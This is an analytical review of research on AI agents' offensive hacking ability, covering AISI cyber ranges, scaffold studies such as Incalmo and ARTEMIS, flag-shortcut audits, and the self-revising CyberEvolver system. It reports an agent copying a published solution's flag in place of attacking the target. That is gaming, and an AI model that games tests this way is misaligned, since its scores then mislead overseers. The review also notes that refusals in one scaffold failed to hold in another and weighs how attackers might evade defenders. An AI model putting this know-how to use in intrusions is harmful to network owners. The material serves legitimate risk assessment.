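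The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, so the results don't show whether the models would have beaten the network as designed. The error matters less for the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same access. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gives both Astra models.

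Active defenders would make long runs less likely to succeed. If, for illustration, each hour of activity carried a 5 percent chance that a defender notices and removes the intruder, a 5.3-hour attack would have a 76 percent chance of finishing, a 15.4-hour attack 45 percent, and a 42.6-hour attack 11 percent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt on the undefended range, but under this assumption the newer model's median run would be about four times as likely to finish. An agent that moved more slowly to avoid notice would lose some of that advantage.

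### The cyber time horizon and its token limit

AISI also tracks progress by estimating each model's cyber time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite of hacking exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

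In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

All these estimates allow 2.5 million tokens per task. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each step would reach that limit after about 50 steps, before it needed its first summary. The estimates therefore miss most of what an agent could gain from a long run, and they miss more for newer models because those benefit most from large budgets. AISI's simple scaffold lowers the scores further. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the sixth on every attempt only after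 AISI removed the limit.

AISI keeps the limit partly to compare models over time. Without it, the best models also succeed so often that their success rate doesn't drop to 80 percent at any task length, so AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI can no longer use the suite to find where that model begins to fail.

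Because every model gets the same small budget, longer runs cannot explain a rising horizon. The rise is good evidence that newer models start each task with more ability, although they may also learn more from the few steps they have.

### Wrong ideas that agents keep

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents divide their effort when they don't know which targets they can break. It left agents to explore 40 vulnerable web services on one machine. The scaffold includes several safeguards against getting stuck. Each agent works on a service for a short time and then hands its findings, including failed attempts, to a successor. Each agent also reviews its own history at 50 and 80 percent of its budget. After three agents have failed on a service, a separate model can suggest a new direction, and the system abandons a service that keeps producing no serious findings.

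Even with this help, the best of the six models, Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only 11 of the 40 flags. The others recovered between five and eight. Four of the models worked through all 40 services, so most of their effort produced no flag. Repeated observations made up less than 5 percent of the total for every model, so the agents were collecting new information rather than looping, but they seldom turned it into a working attack.

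Rani and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how agents handle incorrect hypotheses. Their scores are only indirect evidence for this, since flag counts and repetition rates don't measure how long an agent held on to a wrong hypothesis. An agent that rarely repeats itself can still spend hours collecting new observations to support a wrong hypothesis, and one that captures few flags can have the right hypothesis but lack the skill to exploit it.

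McFadyen and colleagues have more direct evidence, though from general command-line tasks. They tested six models dating from May 2025 to March 2026 and ended a run when a judging model found three consecutive answers equivalent. On TerminalBench, where the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, 21 percent of runs ended this way and 13 percent ran out of tokens. About three in five failed runs therefore ended with the model resubmitting essentially the same rejected answer.

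Such mistakes can be expensive in long runs. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult challenges, this cost fell and then rose as the budget grew. It fell at first because very short runs seldom succeed. They expect that extra steps will eventually go mostly to runs that have already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem the model cannot solve.

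The models of late 2026 seem to recover better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test called CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry an attack from start to finish and recover from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59 percent. A model that made fewer mistakes would also score higher, so the test doesn't isolate recovery. Models released up to early 2026 clearly still persisted with wrong answers, and these overall scores don't show how often the Astra models still do.

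### Better recovery or fewer mistakes

A simple model shows why completion rates cannot separate recovery from starting ability. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake at a fraction f of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and recovers from a fraction r of its mistakes. If the steps are independent and one unrecovered mistake ends the attack, then

chance of finishing = (1 − f(1 − r))³²

The table uses assumed values for f and r.

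| Steps with a mistake | Mistakes the agent recovers from | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 82% | 31% |
| 20% | 92% | 60% |
| 10% | 82% | 56% |

The second and third rows come close to the results of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. Better recovery alone could explain the improvement from one checkpoint to the other, but so could halving the number of mistakes (last row). The first row shows how much a long attack depends on recovery. Without recovery, an agent would have to make mistakes at fewer than 2 percent of steps to finish 60 percent of the time.

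Learning within a run is therefore probably necessary for attacks of this length. But training contributed more to the rise in scores during 2026. The cyber time horizon rose while the token budget stayed fixed, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones long before completing it, despite a large budget. On AISI's CTFs, McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. Better use of long runs alone would not explain that reduction.

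Training has also made long runs more productive. An operator can get both better training and longer runs by switching to a newer model and paying for more tokens, which takes little skill.

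## Experiments that change the tools and keep the model

In its ranges, AISI varied the model and the budget and kept the scaffold simple. Other researchers have kept the model and changed the scaffold, which is the program around the model. Their estimates of how much the scaffold matters differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each team changed. In one study, removing a tool had no clear effect on success. In another, the same model succeeded on 3 networks with one scaffold and on 37 with another.

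### The disagreement of 2024

The dispute began over InterCode CTF, a set of 100 school-level exercises that the Princeton researchers later used. Its creators had solved 40 of the exercises with GPT-4. In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues presented EnIGMA, a scaffold that lets a model work with interactive programs such as debuggers. EnIGMA solved 72 of the exercises, and they credited the interactive tools.

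Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent solved 81 of 85 tasks without any interactive tools. The Palisade Research team had dropped 15 other tasks, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. The agent reasoned before each command, made a plan partway through and had up to five tries per task.

The two scores are closer than they look. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 dropped tasks, it solved 85 percent of the rest. Palisade's agent solved 95 percent, counting a task as solved if any of the five tries worked. The result shows that an agent could do well on these exercises without interactive tools. The Palisade team never added such tools to its agent, so the result leaves open whether they would help.

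Despite the paper's title, its data show a large scaffold effect. With InterCode's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one try and 43 in ten. With the Palisade scaffold, it solved 79 in five tries. The original scaffold showed the model only its most recent steps and truncated most long outputs, while the new one kept the whole history. Some of the gain therefore came from in-context learning that the old scaffold had prevented.

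Turtayev and colleagues also changed one part at a time. Switching to the smaller GPT-4o mini for everything except planning reduced the number of tasks solved by ten, and returning to the old way of reading the model's commands reduced it by eight. Each of the other changes, such as removing the plan or the extra software, reduced it by two to four. Each part probably contributes more to a single run than these figures show, because with five tries a retry can make up for a missing part.

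### Tools that carry out the attack

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) changed much more. In this scaffold, developed at Carnegie Mellon University with Anthropic, the model chooses broad actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and prewritten programs carry them out. The researchers tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five trials of up to 75 minutes on each. They counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one critical asset, meaning key data or control of a key machine, in at least one trial.

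Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo, but on only 3 with an ordinary command line and a prompt that the researchers had written with an expert. Retrying doesn't explain the gap, since both versions had five trials and the model with Incalmo succeeded in all five on 28 networks. Success didn't require collecting every critical asset, which the model with Incalmo did on only nine networks.

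The scaffold also mattered more than model size. In a subset of ten networks, small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it on nine of the ten.

Two further experiments help show where the gain came from. In the first, Singer and colleagues gave models the low-level actions from Incalmo's library, including exploits for known vulnerabilities, but left the models to combine them. None of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. In the second, they replaced prewritten programs with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that issued their own commands. The agent failed on all three networks they tried when they replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines.

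So neither a stock of exploits nor a good division of work was enough, because the models of the time also needed software that carried out most of the steps reliably. Much of Incalmo's gain came from skill that its programmers supplied, rather than from ability in the models that a better prompt could have brought out. Anthropic notes that the developers built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind and would have to add new ones to threaten real networks. The simulated networks also had no active defences, and every attack relied on known vulnerabilities.

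### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested several scaffolds on a real network. The researchers paid ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses, to examine a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. AI agents then worked on the same network while a researcher watched. One of the scaffolds was the team's own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs a changing group of sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings.

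Each finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

total score = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

W runs from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. TC is the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant confirmed the flaw but did not exploit it, TC is the detection difficulty minus a small deduction.

OpenAI's GPT-5 ran in five scaffolds, including Codex, the company's coding agent; CyAgent, a simple agent from earlier research on CTFs; and MAPTA, a multi-agent system for security testing.

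| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Total score | Valid findings | How the run went |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | Worked for 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | Stopped within 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | Stopped in just under two hours |
| Incalmo | 0 | None | Stalled while first exploring the network |
| MAPTA | 0 | None | Refused the task |

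GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals with ARTEMIS, two with Codex, and none with CyAgent. But each scaffold was run only once, and the difference between 53.2 and 19.4 points comes from six valid findings versus four. ARTEMIS also used far more computing because it could keep working after the others had stopped. Persistence is a real benefit of the scaffold, but the comparison can't separate it from the benefit of using more computing.

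Changing the model mattered at least as much as changing the tools. A second version of ARTEMIS, which used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents, scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals. It scored 42 points more than the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which had beaten CyAgent, also running GPT-5, by 34 points.

Incalmo's result of zero, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid sequence of tasks, shows how poorly a specialised scaffold can transfer. The types of tool also determined which flaws an agent could find. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical remote console. ARTEMIS missed it because it could not operate the console properly. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

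ARTEMIS lost almost all of its advantage on Cybench, the set of harder CTFs. GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent with CyAgent, a difference of about one task, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution without adding security knowledge, so it helps little when the target is a single machine. An evaluator who compared the two scaffolds only on CTFs would have concluded that the choice between them hardly mattered.

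In the same study, Claude Code refused the task when running Sonnet 4, and MAPTA refused it when running GPT-5, but ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same models. In 2025, then, a model's refusal in one scaffold did not guarantee refusal in another, which bears on whether a developer can withhold the ability.

This setting was still easier than a real intrusion because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

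### Removing one tool at a time

A group of national AI institutes made much smaller changes in the hacking tests described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The UK, Australian and EU bodies tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F. The agents attempted the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 InterCode tasks ten times each. The testers then changed one setting at a time: the prompt, the tools, the token budget or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

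Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a statistically significant effect on success, which depended most on the choice of exercises. On InterCode, Model E solved 67.5 percent of tasks with the standard prompt and about 62 percent with two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. On Cybench, it solved about 10 percent with each of the three prompts.

The tool result is narrow because the testers removed only the tool for running Python programs. Python itself stayed on the machine, and the agents reached it through the command line. The biggest change was in token use, which rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F on InterCode. With a small token budget, the agents could have run out of tokens and failed. On a monitored network, the additional activity would give defenders more to notice.

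Higher temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, though the report is inconsistent about which model it harmed. The list of key findings names Model F, but the detailed results show a decline for Model E and are more convincing because they include the figures. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different actions Model E tried on InterCode more than doubled, and its average score fell by 39 percent. Trying a wider variety of actions helps a retry-and-search loop only if enough of the new ones are good.

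Seah and colleagues caution that they tested only two models and that their intervals are wide. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 percent of Model F's failed InterCode runs and 13 percent of Model E's. The results support the limited conclusion that small changes to a working scaffold matter little when the agent has a substitute. The study did not test a change as large as Incalmo, which added abilities the models could not replace.

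### Whether better models need less help

By January 2026, newer models could do some of Incalmo's work themselves. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes new tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine of the simulated networks, using only standard open-source tools. In a replica of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the model stole all the simulated personal data in two of five trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year earlier, had failed in all five. Chance could explain that gap, since if the two models were equally good, both successes would fall to the newer one 2 times in 9. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress on five of the nine networks, so it replaced only part of what the toolkit's programmers had supplied.

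*Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for penetration-testing research, describes the same trend across the field. Researchers replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved, although structure can still help small models.

Software engineering shows a similar pattern. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6 to 53.6 percent of a set of programming tasks, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Higher scores leave less room for differences, but the scaffold's effect also shrank as a share of failures. The best scaffold removed 30 percent of the worst one's failures for the older model and 16 percent for the newer ones. However, the second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models.

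Other results point the opposite way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. This contradicted Starace's advance prediction that more capable models would depend less on scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* likewise found that GPT-5.6 Sol still did better in puzzle environments with developer-written procedures, even though it had the information and tools to work them out itself.

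Different scaffolds may also help with different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that every task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, was solvable by Opus 4.5 and by GPT-5.4 in at least one scaffold. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) held one model fixed on hacking challenges and concluded that a combination of scaffolds beats any single one. But picking the best scaffold for each task afterwards requires a verifier and is a form of retrying, so some of this benefit might come from the extra runs.

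The strongest evidence for simple scaffolds is how well they now perform with a strong model. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* tested every model on Cybench with the same simple agent. GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.1 percent of the time, at $1.16 per solved challenge. The year before, ARTEMIS had reached 48.6 percent with GPT-5, under somewhat different conditions. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76.1 percent of the time within $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent within $2.10. It made about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5.

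Refusals, which were counted as failures, affected these scores more than any scaffold could have. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused. With DeepSeek v4 Flash and a plain agent, an attacker can solve most of these exercises for a few dollars and without a developer's permission.

The hacking evidence suggests that scaffolds help less when they supply skills that newer models already have. The evidence that gains persist comes mostly from other kinds of work, where scaffolds help organise what a model can already do. An attacker with a small or old open-weight model should still gain the most from a tool like Incalmo. Limited skill is less of a barrier to using such tools because Singer and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both published their code. Attackers who misused Claude in 2025 also built their own scaffolds.

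### Flags without the intended attack

Many of these comparisons count flags, but an agent can recover a flag without carrying out the attack that the exercise is meant to test. It may find the flag in a readable file, remember it from training or look up a published solution. The Palisade team suspected this in 2024. When it told its agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent still got nine right, though seven of those tasks took only a turn or two and may have been easy.

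Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured the problem using records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. For each attempt, they located the first step that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. They counted a flag as backed by an attack only if the exploit came first. Two models from different companies judged the records separately. Security researchers then checked 92 cases without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7 percent of the verdicts of no demonstrated exploit.

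Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9 percent were obtained through an attack. In another 10.9 percent, the agent deduced the flag, and human reviewers accepted its reasoning. The remaining 16.2 percent were supported by neither an attack nor accepted reasoning. The table gives the median across the six models.

| Exercises | Attempts that recovered the flag | Recovered flags backed by an attack |
|---|---|---|
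| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Counting only flags backed by an attack changed the ranking of the models and lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper calls these figures percentages, but they match its counts only as percentage points. The reduction varied much more between sets of exercises than between models, from 11.4 points on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode.

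Of the roughly 171 unsupported flags, 151 were exposed in the environment and 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one of those 17 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. The distinction matters for judging danger because a real intruder can use an exposed password they find, but no published solution exists for an ordinary company's network.

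Milner and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold, so they can't show whether some scaffolds produce more shortcuts than others. A 2026 study they cite, CTFusion, gives reason to suspect that some do. Adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.6 to 24.1 percent, and several of the flags came from public solutions. A new tool can raise a CTF score partly by making answers easier to find. Exposed flags can also hide a real scaffold effect, because an agent may pick them up whatever tools it has. This is another reason to be cautious about the joint exercise's finding of no clear effect.

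A correction of nearly 30 points on InterCode would erase the gap of about ten points between EnIGMA and Palisade's plain agent. The improvement within the Palisade study is more robust. GPT-4o went from 51 percent in ten tries with the old scaffold to 93 percent in five with the new one. Even if the whole 29.8-point correction applied only to the new scaffold, a gain of about 12 points would remain. This assumes that a correction from 2026 models also fits a model from 2024, which nobody has checked.

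Flag counts can also understate progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit for intermediate steps in ten challenges. No agent had captured the final flag in any of them in preliminary tests, but the best of ten moderately priced models completed 35 percent of the steps on average. On exercises that hard, counting only final flags would score good and bad scaffolds alike at zero.

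Incalmo had to obtain data or control of machines inside a network, and ARTEMIS had to report flaws that the researchers and the university's IT staff could confirm, so neither result depends on flags. These results are the best evidence that a scaffold can greatly increase what a fixed model achieves, although in both cases the team that built the winning scaffold also designed the test.

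## CyberEvolver and the value of learning from failed attempts

In most of those experiments, people wrote the better scaffold. In *CyberEvolver*, from May 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai left that work to the model. When a run fails, the model reads the record of it and revises the agent's scaffold, but not the model's weights, before the next run against the same target. The system therefore combines a retry-and-search loop with scaffold changes. The revisions matter only if they achieve more than running the original agent again would.

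### Why plain retrying is the right control

Any method that responds to failure gets more than one run, and extra runs alone raise the score. Comparing the revised agents with a single run of the original would therefore credit revision with gains that came from retrying. The Fudan researchers ran the unchanged starting agent 16 times on every target and counted the target as solved if any run succeeded. The revised agents got at most 16 runs per target, so the starting agent's score serves as an empirical ceiling on what retrying alone could achieve.

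Methods that look better than a single run can lose that advantage against repeated attempts that use the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods on mathematics problems with small open-weight models. It compared them with repeated sampling, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. With the same number of tokens, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and methods in which the model inspected its own output did worse in all 18 comparisons. A hacking agent has more to learn from than these models, which had no way to check an answer, because it gets replies from its target and a verifier checks its result at the end.

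AI developers that share experience can also do worse than those that work independently. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), AI developers wrote and improved programs that play games. Four independent developers succeeded on 44.7 percent of 170 tasks, counting the best result on each task. A team of four that exchanged code and evidence midway succeeded on 39.4 percent under the same limits.

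### What the revised agents solved

The Fudan researchers used four open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. They tested them on 192 CTFs from New York University's annual contest, the 33 penetration-testing tasks of AutoPenBench, and the 40 tasks of CVE-Bench, which are based on severe, publicly documented flaws in real web applications. CVE-Bench has a one-day version, which describes the flaw to the agent, and a zero-day version, in which the agent has to find it.

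The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the four models. ACE updates only written notes, and the last column uses the better of two human-designed agents for each model.

| Test set | Starting agent, 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | Revised agents, up to 16 runs | ACE, notes on each target, 16 runs | Human-designed agents, 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTFs | 19.3 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 29.3 |
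| AutoPenBench | 32.4 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 65.9 | 48.5 | 34.8 |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 14.9 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 30.6 | 21.9 | 23.8 |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 18.9 | 27.0 | 30.6 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 28.1 |
| Average | 21.4 | 28.1 | 29.5 | 43.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 |

Revising the agent beat plain retrying by 13.6 percentage points on average, and it did better with every model on every test set. That advantage is much larger than the one prompt refinement had over plain retrying in the Princeton test. The largest gain was Qwen3-235B's on AutoPenBench, from 8 tasks solved to 21. In one CTF challenge that only 4.1 percent of 1,096 human teams had solved, the starting agent spent a whole run on a dead end, while a later revision found the flag in 18 steps.

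Plain retrying had almost stopped helping by the fourth run, since the next 12 runs added only 1.4 points. That small gap also limits what further retries could add. Suppose the starting agent solves a task in exactly one of its 16 runs. Four runs drawn from the 16 miss that success three times in four, so the task contributes 0.75 of a task to the gap between pass@4 and pass@16. A gap of 1.4 points therefore leaves room for at most 1.9 percent of tasks of this kind. If p is the chance that one run solves a task, then

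(1 − p)¹⁶ · [1 − (1 − p)¹⁶] ≤ 16p(1 − p)¹⁵

The left side is the chance that the agent first solves the task in a second batch of 16 runs, and the right side is the chance that it solves the task exactly once in the first batch. Doubling the number of plain runs should therefore add less than about two points on average, much less than 13.6.

The limit on what more retrying could add is less certain on the one-day tasks, where the agent already knew what the flaw was. Going from 4 to 16 runs added 3.6 points on these tasks, so another 16 runs could add as much as about 4.8, compared with revision's gain of 6.9. The paper's appendix also lists slightly fewer successes for the revised agents on CVE-Bench than its main results do. With the lower counts, the one-day gain falls to 5.0 points and the overall average to 12.8. More retrying might therefore have matched most of revision's gain on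 the one-day tasks.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. On CVE-Bench, each model gained between two and seven tasks out of 40, which is often small enough to be due to chance. The CTF results are stronger evidence. With Kimi-K2.5, for example, the revised agents solved 105 of 192 tasks, while the starting agent solved 76. Chance is also less likely because all four models improved, although they attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

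Some of these successes may come from memory. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that removing 71 cases of memorised solutions cut the mean success rate in one comparison by 29 percentage points. The Fudan researchers blocked web access and checked whether agents had submitted flags without working on the target. They found that successful agents had generally worked on it, but they could not rule out earlier exposure. Memory would also help the starting agent, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the difference between them.

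### Where the budgets were unequal

The main comparison allows both methods the same number of runs, and the revised agents used 17.5 percent fewer tokens, about 4.9 million per target compared with 5.9 million for plain retrying. At the price AISI paid for its CTF runs, that is roughly a dollar per target. Both methods stop once they solve a target, so the method that solves more targets also saves more runs. The paper describes its totals as sums over the runs, so they may leave out the model calls that analysed failures and wrote revisions. Those calls would have to use about a million tokens per target to cancel the saving.

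The comparison with written notes is less fair. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model records strategies and mistakes in a growing set of notes, which it reads before later tasks. ACE improved results on everyday software tasks by an average of 10.6 percent over other methods. The Fudan researchers tested a version that shares one set of notes across all targets. They scored it at pass@4, but their main table subtracts the starting agent's pass@16 from its score. The *CyberEvolver* project page also labels the ACE column "16".

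This mismatch makes shared notes look worse than they were. They averaged 26.1 percent, 3.4 points below 16 plain runs but only 2.0 points below four plain runs. So even with an equal number of runs, notes from other targets did not help on average.

The fairer test of ACE, shown in the table, kept separate notes for each target and allowed 16 attempts. Keeping notes scored 3.8 points higher than plain retrying, and revising the scaffold scored 9.7 points higher than keeping notes. ACE used 23 percent fewer tokens than the revised agents over the same number of attempts, so a few more attempts with notes might have narrowed the gap.

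The human-designed agents had the largest handicap. The Fudan researchers also scored them at pass@4, but their resource records list 576 runs on the 192 CTFs for each of these agents and models, or three runs per task. The researchers argue that more runs would have helped little because the starting agent had levelled off by then. But the starting agent uses a different scaffold, and it levelled off later on the one-day tasks. The reported lead of 14.0 points over human designs is therefore probably too large. With four runs, the simple starting agent scored 28.1 percent, almost as high as the better human-designed agent's 29.0 percent.

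CVE-Bench offers a better comparison with human designs than the CTFs do, because the multi-agent system used more tokens there than the revised agents did. On the zero-day tasks, the multi-agent system used about 8.9 million tokens per target and solved 23.8 percent, while the revised agents used 7.0 million and solved 30.6 percent. On the one-day tasks, it used 8.3 million and solved 28.1 percent, while the revised agents used 5.0 million and solved 37.5 percent. With Kimi-K2.5, however, the revised agents' zero-day lead was a single task. On the CTFs, the multi-agent system used less than a fifth of the revised agents' tokens, so its lower score there is weak evidence about which design is better.

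These mismatches don't affect the comparison with plain retrying, but they make it hard to say how much better automated revision is than good human work.

### Learning from failure or trying something different

Sixteen runs of one scaffold tend to repeat the same behavior, while the revised agents differ from one another. Some of the gain could therefore come from variety rather than from learning from failures, as with prompt refinement in the Princeton test. The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, partly separate the two effects.

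In these ablations, the full system solved 37.5 percent of tasks, the same as its result with Kimi-K2.5 on the zero-day tasks. Replacing the detailed analysis of each failure with a plain summary lowered the score to 32.5 percent, and following a single line of revisions instead of comparing several lowered it to 30.0 percent. With 40 tasks, the full system solved only two and three more than these reduced versions. Both still beat plain retrying, which solved 20.0 percent.

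A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of scaffold variety. HGM, a method for improving coding agents, also rewrites scaffolds, but it chooses among them by how often they succeed. The Fudan researchers gave it 640 runs on the zero-day tasks with Kimi-K2.5, the same total as 16 runs on each of the 40 tasks. Its many variants together solved 25.0 percent of the tasks. So changing the scaffold was not enough to produce most of CyberEvolver's gain, and the information in failed runs probably matters. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, including the kinds of changes they tend to make, and the comparison covers only one model and one test set.

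The experiment also does not test the obvious alternative, one long run. The single-agent baselines had at most 30 steps per run, and CyberEvolver's runs averaged between 22 and 29, so many runs probably ended because they reached a limit. AISI found that newer models keep making progress over tens of millions of tokens. An agent that could use all 4.9 million tokens in one run might have noticed its own mistakes and not needed a revised scaffold.

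Using a better model may also help more than revising the agent. The paper cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90 percent of zero-day tasks on an older version of CVE-Bench in single runs, more than twice the best revised agent's score. The older version had grading errors that inflated some scores, and OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Revision is most useful to an attacker who cannot get the strongest model. The four models in the Fudan study ran on a single server with eight high-end chips, where no outside company could monitor or stop them.

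An agent can also get better at attacking without the system getting better at revising it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found that only four of the studies it examined, or 15 percent, compared an earlier and a later version of the system that makes improvements, from the same starting point and with equal budgets. CyberEvolver measures how many targets the revised agents solve but does not make this comparison, so it gives no evidence that each round of revision makes the next one more effective.

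### What the method needs from its target

The operator needs a verifier to know when to stop. Every target in the study had an automatic check, such as a matching flag or a service that confirmed the attack. But these checks can be wrong. The checks for CVE-Bench's WordPress tasks originally counted any change in application state as a success, including WordPress's own database updates during startup. The Fudan researchers corrected this before scoring. With a faulty check, the loop would stop early and keep an agent that had achieved nothing.

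Revision also requires a target that remains accessible after failed attempts. The study started an isolated copy of the target for each run, so failures locked no accounts and alerted no defenders. On a live system, revision is more exposed to detection than plain retrying, because plain retrying gets most of its successes within four runs and the extra successes from revision come after failures. If each failure had a 20 percent chance of shutting the attacker out, about half of attackers would still have access after three failures, but only 4 percent would after 15.

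Limiting failed attempts gives less protection when the attacker can obtain a copy of the target. CVE-Bench consists largely of applications that anyone can install, and an attack developed on a copy could work against every organisation running the same vulnerable version. A company's internal network is much harder to reproduce. For widely used software, quick patching may therefore matter more than limits on failed attempts.

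An attacker could also practise on other targets beforehand, but the Fudan researchers did not test whether a revised scaffold helps on a new target. The poor results from shared notes suggest that lessons transfer badly between very different tasks, but lessons can transfer well between similar ones. In *SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya et al., 2026), models wrote guidance from fewer than 200 practice tasks, each requiring the agent to reproduce a known software flaw. On new tasks of the same kind, the guidance raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 49 to 67.5 percent. It also raised the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 38 to 65 percent, compared with 55 percent when that model used guidance it had written itself.

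Each new task in that study got a single run, so the results do not show whether the guidance works better than retrying with equal resources. But a single run is the right measure for a target that allows only one attempt. The practice stage also used descriptions of the flaws and their patches, which exist only for flaws that somebody has already found. An otherwise similar experiment without these descriptions produced a smaller gain, from 36 to 45 percent.

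## Training open-weight models on hacking tasks

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which stayed fixed as CyberEvolver's agents improved. In the Princeton test, fine-tuning on 33 successful runs did little to improve the success rate on a single attempt, but 33 runs is very little data. Other researchers have used hundreds or thousands, and OpenAI has used its own training methods to find out how dangerous one of its models could become.

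Developers can train a model on past runs in three ways. In copying, they train it to reproduce the actions in successful runs only. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions in its successful runs more likely and those in its failed runs less likely. The third method extracts something useful from failed runs and trains the model on that. For hacking, there is a fair amount of public evidence on copying, less on reinforcement learning and almost none on the third method.

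### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how, before the release, the company trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at hacking and, separately, at biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

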